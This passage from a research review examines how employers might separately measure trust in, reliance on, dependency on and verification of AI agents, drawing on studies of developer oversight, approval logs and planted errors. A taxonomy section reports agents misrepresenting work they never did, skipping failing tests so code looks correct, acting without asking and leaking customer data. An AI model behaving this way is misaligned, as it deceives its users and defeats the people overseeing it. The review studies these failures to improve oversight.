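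People who steered the agent more could explain their notebooks better but finished less of them; observed involvement had a correlation of 0.73 with understanding and −0.59 with completeness. One designer sent two prompts, got a complete notebook and scored zero on the questions about its contents. Another spent the half hour asking the agent questions and ended with almost nothing built.

The time limit probably explains much of this trade-off, since people with several days could have both asked their questions and finished. The correlation doesn't show that involvement produces understanding, because experts tended to steer more and knew more to begin with. The researchers also judged both involvement and understanding partly from participants' spoken comments, so someone who talked knowledgeably might have scored higher on both.

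Participants did not rate their own involvement accurately. The 12 novices rated it 1.08 levels higher than the observers did, on average. Five of them matched the observers, and the other seven overstated their involvement by an average of nearly two levels. None of the eight experts matched the observers, but their average gap was only −0.12 because three rated themselves too high and five too low.

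The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. The question asked what role agents can play in people's typical work, whereas the observers rated a single unfamiliar task. A designer who directs an agent closely on design work but defers to it on statistics could have answered accurately. The observers' ratings were also uncertain, as they initially agreed on the exact level for only half of the participants, although they never differed by more than one level. The researchers call the study exploratory, and because it covered only 20 people from one company, its correlations are best treated as hypotheses.

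### Oversight before, during and after the task

One rating for a whole session doesn't show when a person was involved. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found four kinds of oversight work:

- *Setting limits beforehand*: one developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
- *Planning together*: developers revised the agent's plan, split the task into small pieces or wrote the crucial lines of code themselves.
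- *Watching*: developers glanced at the agent's log while it worked and stopped it if it went wrong, though they rarely did this.
- *Reviewing afterwards*: developers read the changes, ran tests or asked another model to judge the result.

Measuring only review would underrate a developer who prevents mistakes by setting tight limits. The balance probably also depends on the work. These developers mostly gave agents small, quick tasks, so there was little to watch. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

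When reviewing, the developers took shortcuts. They judged the output by the agent's plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. A plan looks the same whether or not the agent followed it, so reading it doesn't verify the result. Tests can reveal only the kinds of errors they cover. Trusting the agent because a subject is unfamiliar provides no evidence that the output is right. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that "they looked legit".

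Approving a plan without reading it closely isn't always over-reliance. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, five of whom had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Often they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result instead. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line, and would look careless if judged only by a record of plan approvals.

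Approvals and interruptions also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in around 9% of turns (the work that follows one message), compared with 5% for new users.

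Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving every action and instead intervening when something needs attention. This is plausible, but both behaviours have other explanations. People may turn off approvals because the agent has a good record, or because the requests annoy them. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once they turn approvals off, they have to interrupt the agent instead, even if they are no more watchful than before.

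Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who try the agent and give up, so the figures don't establish that experience itself changes how people oversee agents.

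Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is difficult even for people looking for mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, ten of 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task produced a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. In the second, participants judged finished answers, and those who accepted wrong ones often said the agent's process seemed reasonable.

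For the third study, the researchers designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the log, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but did so faster with the new one.

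When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence in that judgement was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The sample is small, but an employer judging the interface by staff confidence would have thought it a clear improvement.

### The failures that users report

The advice formulas treat outputs as right or wrong, but an agent can produce the right output in a way its user would object to. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines an *agentic delegation failure* as any case in which an agent departs from the user's expectations about how it should carry out a task. The researchers searched 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities with the help of a language model and found 6,623 descriptions of such failures. Their taxonomy has 23 categories in seven groups.

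| Group | Example | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | The agent keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence failure | It ignores an instruction or departs from an approved plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | It reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundary failure | It takes a consequential step without asking | 15.7% |
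| Social norm violation | It expresses more certainty than it should | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | It reveals customers' names | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | It skips failing tests so that the rest pass | 1.9% |

Some of these failures would get past the developers' shortcuts. Departures from the expected or approved course of work alone make up 11.5% of the reports, and an agent that skips failing tests can make bad code look correct. Other failures wouldn't show up in the output. If the analyst's agent wrote an accurate report but sent customers' names to an outside service while writing it, checking every figure against the ledger wouldn't reveal the leak.

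The shares reflect what people post about, which can differ from what happens most often. Mittal and colleagues also showed written examples to 73 experienced users and asked whether they had encountered each kind of failure. The categories these users had experienced most weren't the ones Reddit users reported most (correlation 0.03).

The users also rated the more severe categories as harder to notice (−0.61). If they are right, a count of the problems employees report would tend to miss the most serious ones. However, the users were rating written scenarios, and nobody tested whether they would notice the failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only considered it plausible. That is partly inevitable, since people don't know about the failures they missed.

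### What could be measured instead

Researchers and employers could measure several other things when people delegate to agents. None of the measures below is an established test of over-reliance.

The most direct measure is the level of delegation, which observers can rate from recordings, as they did with the hiring task. A more detailed measure counts how many decisions the user makes. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, a language model attributed about 70% of planning decisions (what to do) to the user, but only 20% of execution decisions (how to do it). But a high level of delegation isn't necessarily over-reliance. Dee's choice to hand over all her receipts, for example, may be sensible.

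Whether experts appear to delegate more or less can also depend on how delegation is measured. In the hiring task, experts more often kept control of the work, but in Anthropic's data each message from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. An expert who writes precise instructions may leave more of the actions to the agent while still making more of the decisions.

The scope of the permissions a person grants is easier to record, because the agent's settings show it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. But granting the same permission can be harmless on a test copy of a database and reckless on the real one. Settings may also reflect someone else's choice. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated approval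 the default for new sessions on several plans, so a user who had never changed the settings could appear to trust the agent more.

A record of approvals is hard to interpret without knowing what the person approved. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests and reject 39% of plans. These rates alone don't show that users review plans more carefully than requests, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless.

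Planting errors solves this problem, because the researcher knows which outputs are wrong. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request per session with a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that people pay less attention as requests accumulate. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, though, and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to support its move to automated approval.

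Planted errors have further drawbacks in an office. Staff who know about them may check more carefully than usual, and the employer has to remove any missed errors before a report reaches a client. The result also depends on which error is planted, since someone who would refuse an obviously dangerous command might still miss label leakage. The employer also has to count rejections of good work, because a person who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

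Asking people to explain the result would identify someone like the designer who had a complete notebook but couldn't describe it. It wouldn't necessarily show whether they can spot a mistake. In the hiring task, four of seven experts could explain which features their model used, but only two participants recognised or avoided the flaw. How well people do on an explanation test also depends on what they knew before they used the agent, and the test would be unfair to Dee, who doesn't need to explain how the agent files each receipt.

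Agents sometimes report work they haven't done, so it's important to have independent evidence of completion. If an agent is supposed to pay an invoice, the bank's record is better evidence than the agent's summary. For coding, Anthropic uses a measure called *verified success*, which counts a session only if a language model judges that it succeeded and finds at least one firm sign of success, such as passing tests. By this measure, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise.

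Such evidence can show that the work exists but not that it is sound, because a notebook with label leakage still runs from start to finish and reports high accuracy. Anthropic's measure also relies partly on users confirming that they got what they wanted, so a user who is pleased with a flawed notebook can make the session look more successful.

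## Whether the constructs need separate measures

To measure trust, reliance, dependency and verification separately, an employer would need a questionnaire, a log, some planted errors and a planned outage. A single over-reliance score would be much cheaper. The argument for the extra trouble runs roughly as follows:

1. Trust, reliance, dependency and verification are different kinds of thing: an attitude, a behaviour, a condition and an activity.
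2. Each can change while the others stay the same.
3. Each calls for a different remedy when it goes wrong.
4. So anyone who uses one score for all of them will sometimes choose the wrong remedy.

### What the names hide

A questionnaire may not measure the constructs separately, even though their definitions differ. Lau and colleagues wrote items for five aspects of critical thinking about AI, including scepticism and openness. When 270 people answered them, the items formed only three groups, and neither scepticism nor openness formed a separate group.

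Psychologists call it the *jingle fallacy* when people assume two things are the same because they share a name, and the *jangle fallacy* when they assume two things are different because they have different names.

The word "reliance" invites the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. Most experiments on AI advice measure reliance by counting participants' decisions, but *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measures "intended reliance", which is how willing participants say they are to rely on a system in later tasks. The paper states this difference clearly, but a reader who grouped its results with studies of switch fractions would be comparing what people say they will do with what other people did.

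The word "dependence" is even more ambiguous. *From AI adaptation to innovation*, a study of employees, uses the item "I depend on the AI system for the completion of my work" to measure reliance on AI. Chen would agree with it because he can't work without his agent. Dee might agree because her agent files all her receipts, although she could start filing them herself tomorrow.

Two papers also use different names for the same measure. *Show me the evidence* describes its questionnaire as a measure of trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the same questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance" and reports the same correlations, including one of 0.26 with how often people used the AI's explanations. Someone reviewing the literature could count this result twice, once for trust and once for reliance, and mistake the repetition for confirmation.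 "Trust" is the more suitable name because participants rated their beliefs and intentions, and the experiment separately recorded whether they used the AI's verdicts.

Having people sort the items is an easy way to catch such problems. Lau and colleagues gave their 30 items to 24 outsiders, who matched each one to a dimension. In the first round, 16 items fell short of the required agreement. After three more rounds of rewriting and cutting, 27 items remained, and the judges placed them as intended 96% of the time. Researchers could do the same with a mixed set of items on trust, reliance, dependency and verification. Judges would probably put "I completely trust the information provided by GAI", which now counts towards a dependence score, with the trust items.

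### Do the constructs move independently?

Only a few studies have measured more than one of the constructs in the same people. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 360 Chinese students questionnaires on trust and dependence (*Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence*). *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) compares scores on a trust scale with self-reported signs of addiction. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) measured trust, RAIR and RSR in 223 dermatologists (*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*).

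| Constructs | Study | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and dependency | Zhu and colleagues | 0.60 |
| Trust and self-reported addiction | *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* | 0.38 |
| Trust and use of the AI's verdicts | *Show me the evidence* | 0.43 |
| Trust and rightly switching to the AI's answer (RAIR) | Küper and colleagues | 0.24 |
| Trust and rightly keeping one's own answer (RSR) | Küper and colleagues | −0.21 |
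| Trust and use of evidence | *Show me the evidence* | −0.29 |
| Trust and double-checking | Pyae | 0.01 |
| Checking and wholesale delegation | *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* | −0.09 |

All of these correlations are below 0.8, the conventional limit for distinct constructs. Even at a correlation of 0.60, about 29 of every 100 students with above-average trust would have below-average dependence. Zhu, Ma and colleagues also report that a single factor fit their data badly (a comparative fit index of 0.49). But that model combined trust and dependence with perceived empowerment and perceived threat. The last two were almost unrelated (0.03), so the model would have fit badly even if trust and dependence were one construct. A fairer test would merge only trust and dependence.

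How the constructs were measured explains some of the pattern. Trust and dependency correlate most strongly, but in both studies people rated them on questionnaires in one sitting, where a good mood or a habit of agreeing can raise both scores. Trust correlates less strongly with what people did. To separate the effect of the method from the relationship between the constructs, researchers would need to measure each construct in at least two ways.

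However, two self-reports can also be almost unrelated. In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, 382 American undergraduates rated how much they check AI text against authoritative sources and how much they hand their writing over to AI and accept its output by default. The two ratings correlated at only −0.09, although one would expect students who hand over their writing and accept the output by default to do little checking.

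Amount of use may be hiding a stronger relationship, because students who rarely write with AI have little reason to agree with either set of items. The same survey measured use of AI for small jobs such as rephrasing, which had correlations of 0.28 with checking and 0.53 with wholesale delegation. Holding that use constant, the correlation between checking and delegation is

(−0.09 − 0.28 × 0.53) / √((1 − 0.28²)(1 − 0.53²)) ≈ −0.29.

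That is more plausible, but still far too weak for one score to replace the other.

Küper and colleagues' results are the most useful for an employer because they compare trust with good and bad reliance separately. The dermatologists judged 24 pictures of skin lesions, saw advice from an AI that was right about 19 of them, and could then revise their answers, which they seldom did. Their RAIR was 0.10 and their RSR was 0.86. Küper and colleagues report that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in RAIR and 21% of that in RSR, but their test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The reported percentages match the sizes of the correlations in the table.

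Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were better at accepting good advice (RAIR) and worse at rejecting bad advice (RSR), so you couldn't tell from a rise in trust whether their reliance had improved. One extra point of trust on the five-point scale was associated with a RAIR about 5 percentage points higher and an RSR about 7 points lower. If trust caused those differences, an extra point would have corrected about 69 of the 1,384 cases where only the AI was right, and turned right answers into wrong ones in about 40 of the 569 cases where only the doctor was right. Diagnoses would then have been slightly more accurate overall, even though over-reliance had increased.

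Experiments can also show that two constructs are separate, if the same change affects one and not the other. In *Show me the evidence*, 83% of participants who got no explanation of the AI's verdicts opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got different kinds of explanation. The groups did not differ detectably in trust or in use of the verdicts. An employer who added explanations to an agent's reports and then ran a trust survey could therefore miss a large drop in checking. Less checking did no obvious harm in this study, as all three groups accepted wrong verdicts at similar rates (32% to 39%).

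The same trait can be associated with less trust but more reliance. The 407 participants in *Personalized to Persuade* decided whether a flood-prone city should approve a budget that experts recommended, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. People who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted the assistant's competence less but relied on the assistant more. Neither side of the budget question was the correct answer, so this isn't evidence of over-reliance. People who trusted the assistant more also relied on it more, so trust and reliance differed only in how they related to AI literacy.

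A separate measure should also improve predictions. Suppose the share of errors employees let through correlates at 0.25 with trust and −0.40 with checking, and trust and checking correlate at −0.29. Trust alone would explain about 6% of the variation in that share, and the two together about 18%. If the checking measure were little more than trust in reverse, correlating at −0.95 with trust and −0.25 with the share of errors let through, adding it would leave the figure at about 6%. None of the studies in the table made this comparison for errors at work.

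*To cheat or not to cheat?* comes closest to measuring all four constructs together. It reports a survey of 1,045 Chinese undergraduates about their trust, dependence, habitual checking and use of unchecked output. But all of these measures are self-reported, and no one tested the students' dependence by taking the AI away.

### Do they need different remedies?

The remedies can differ. Ana needs more time to check rather than a course on AI's failings. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* describes students who already trust human experts but would keep avoiding them unless asking became less awkward.

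Interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, worsened it in five, and had no clear effect in six. An employer could therefore identify the right construct and still lack a remedy that works.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* concludes from Bo and colleagues' experiment that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. If so, warnings might be more useful for people who trust AI too much than for those who over-rely on it out of habit. But a disclaimer improved people's use of advice on the experiment's LSAT questions, so warnings can change behaviour too.

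Some remedies may also serve several purposes. A day each month without the agent would keep Chen in practice and might give an overconfident colleague a better idea of what the agent adds. To test the third premise directly, researchers could randomly assign staff to two groups, one receiving remedies chosen from each person's separate scores and the other all receiving the same training. If both groups did equally well, the separate scores would have made no practical difference.

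### Verí's review of existing measures

Daniele Verí's *Beyond AI Literacy*, from September 2026, covers 24 publications relevant to measuring how competently people use generative AI. Of these, 22 report on a measure, one compares people's self-ratings with their test results, and one is Dhanorkar and colleagues' interview study of developers. Verí sorts what the measures cover into four domains:

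- *Knowledge and use*: understanding AI and applying it.
- *Epistemic oversight*: checking whether sources and evidence support the AI's claims.
- *Reliance calibration*: dividing mental work between oneself and the AI.
- *Operational control*: limiting, supervising and correcting agents that use tools.

He then rates how well 20 instruments cover each domain, treating short and long versions of the same test as one. The counts are:

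| Domain | Strong | Partial | Weak | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and use | 14 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Epistemic oversight | 6 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Reliance calibration | 1 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Operational control | 0 | 2 | 1 | 17 |

The only strong measure of reliance is Hou and colleagues' questionnaire, in which students describe their own behaviour. The two partial measures of operational control are a set of teamwork measures from a game and a scenario from robotics training in the US Navy. The weak measure of operational control is a questionnaire for university staff with a single item about customising an agent.

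Verí argues for keeping reliance, trust and dependency separate. Trust can explain why someone relied on an AI, but it does not show that they were right to. Dependency is a harmful pattern of use rather than a low level of skill, so he thinks a dependency score should not count toward a total AI literacy score.

No validated measure for individuals in the review covers all the skills needed to supervise agents, though some instruments cover a few. Supervisors need to grant only the permissions a task requires, notice when new evidence makes an approved plan obsolete, and decide whether to continue, go back or start again. They also need to keep review separate from the original work, stop parallel agents from interfering with one another, require evidence that the work is done, and report any checks that failed or never ran. Even separate scores for trust, reliance, dependency and verification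 could miss gaps in these skills. For example, an analyst could have well-calibrated trust and check every figure but still let her agent delete a shared folder.

Verí made the ratings alone, and his search was targeted rather than exhaustive. The table is good evidence that the instruments are meant to measure different things. As he acknowledges, it doesn't show that using them together leads to better decisions about staff.

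The review also combines three studies in which the same people rated their own AI literacy and took an objective test. People who rated themselves higher did hardly any better on the tests, with a pooled correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156).

This estimate is fragile. All three studies come from one research programme and used the same family of self-rating questionnaires with German-speaking adults. One study of 2,131 people carries 77% of the weight, and its reported p-value of 0.11 doesn't match its correlation of 0.05, which should give a p-value of about 0.02 in a sample of that size. Without that study, the pooled correlation is 0.107 and the interval runs from −0.75 to 0.83, which is too wide to rule out much.

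The result also concerns literacy, not reliance, so it doesn't show that people misreport how often they check an agent's work or how badly they would cope without it. It is still a reason to be wary of an employee's untested claim to be good at spotting AI errors.

### The case for fewer measures

A trust questionnaire takes less than a minute and predicts whether people intend to use a system, which may be enough for an employer judging whether staff will welcome a new agent. It is a poor basis for deciding who needs help with errors. *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* found that trust in AI correlated with positive attitudes to AI (0.635), but not significantly with how much an answer's source affected whether people accepted it.

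A long set of questionnaires can also produce bad data. In the survey for *To cheat or not to cheat?*, 115 of 1,160 respondents gave the same answer to all 41 items. They took a median of 106 seconds, compared with 222 for everyone else. These respondents appeared to check AI output and to use it unchecked to the same degree, although the two were negatively related in the rest of the sample. Including them would distort the correlations that researchers use to judge whether constructs are separate. Zhu, Ma and colleagues discarded more than half of their 739 questionnaires because the answers were rushed, repetitive or inconsistent. Length may not be the main cause, since some people rush through short surveys too. The risk of bad data is still a sound objection to asking many questions, but not to separate measures, because an employer can observe reliance and verification without asking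 anyone.

Highly correlated factors sometimes justify a single score. In the survey of American undergraduates, using AI for small writing jobs and using it as a brainstorming partner correlated at 0.77, or 0.89 once the model allowed for random error. A model that merged them fit much worse, but one score would rank students by how much they use AI almost as well as two. Separate scores can also be too unreliable to use. Verí describes a 12-item AI literacy test in which a six-topic model fit the data, but each topic had so few items that only the total score was reliable. The correlations in the table don't justify a single score for trust and checking, since they are close to zero or weakly negative.

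Employers probably don't need to study anyone's attitudes if the rate of errors in finished work is low and the errors do little harm, as with Dee's receipts. But the same error rate can have very different causes. Suppose an agent gets 5% of figures wrong and staff catch four fifths of the errors, so 1% of the figures in finished work are wrong. The firm then buys an agent that gets only 1% wrong, and the staff stop checking. The error rate in finished work is still 1%. If an update made the new agent as inaccurate as the old one, that rate would rise to 5%, because nobody would be catching the errors.

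The error rate also doesn't measure dependency. Chen's finished work has no errors, but Chen can't finish any work when the agent is down. A firm that can't tolerate an outage should measure dependency even if its error rate is very low.

### When measurement becomes surveillance

A log of which files each person opened before sending a report can also show who arrives late, works slowly or takes long lunches. An employer who starts using the log to find weak checks might later use it to choose whom to dismiss.

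That would be unfair, partly because individual results are so uncertain. Suppose an analyst catches 80% of errors in the long run and her employer plants five. She has about a 26% chance of catching three or fewer, which would give her a score of 60% at best. Among a dozen such analysts, a few would probably score that low by chance.

It would also spoil the data. Staff who know that the log counts opened ledgers can open one for ten seconds without reading it. People who fear for their jobs will prepare for a removal test or hide how much they need the agent. Logs also don't record people's reasons. Biswas and Lin say that private beliefs and later decisions remain largely unobserved in chatbot records.

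An employer can reduce these risks by telling staff what it records, reporting results by team, deleting the raw logs and keeping the data out of appraisals. Individuals could still see their own scores. These steps make it harder to match remedies to people, so the employer may have to let staff volunteer for help instead of assigning it.

### A minimal set for the workplace

The following set has one measure for each construct. It is a proposal that nobody has validated.

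- *Trust*: the three-item short form of the Trust in Automation Scale. The items in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) refer to "the AI tool", but the employer should name one agent and one task.
- *Reliance*: how many of an agent's wrong outputs, and how many of its correct ones, a person uses in a sample with planted errors.
- *Verification*: how many of the outputs they open they compare with a source.
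- *Dependency*: how much of their normal work they complete to the usual standard in a week without the agent.

Besides measures of the worker, the employer needs to know the agent's usual error rate on the work and the consequences of an error.

Suppose each of the four invented workers has 100 tasks that an agent could do, and its output is wrong on ten of them. Their scores might look like this:

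| | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 2.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Wrong outputs used, of 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Correct outputs used, of 90 | 90 | 9 | 90 | 90 |
| Outputs checked, of those opened | 4 of 100 | 8 of 10 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Normal work done without the agent | 45% | 95% | 10% | 80% |
| Suggested remedy | More time to check, or fewer reports | Help to find tasks where the agent saves time | A longer test, then training or a backup | None while errors stay rare and cheap |

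An employer who had only the trust scores would worry most about Ben, who hardly uses the agent, and least about Ana, who lets through nine of its ten errors. An employer who had only the record of errors would identify Ana and Dee, but Chen would have a perfect score. Only the removal test reveals his problem, and a longer test would show whether he lacks skill or time.

Ana and Dee have similar scores for reliance and verification but need different responses. Ana's reports contain figures that other people act on, so the errors she misses could have serious consequences. The errors Dee misses are usually rare and minor, and the planted errors make her look far more careless than she is in her ordinary work.

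Ben may not need a remedy. To find out, the employer would have to time him writing the instructions and doing the task himself.

The set leaves out permissions and the other skills on Verí's list, and a small firm may not be able to go a week without its agent. The firm could start with one day, or with a questionnaire item such as "I have trouble completing work or other responsibilities without generative AI", from the Generative AI Dependency Scale, though a recruit who has never worked without an agent could only guess at the answer.

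Researchers could validate the four measures by giving them to several hundred employees and then following their work. Verí suggests collecting samples of finished work after 30 and 60 days. If the four measures predicted later errors and damage from outages no better than a trust score and an error rate did, employers could reasonably keep only those two.
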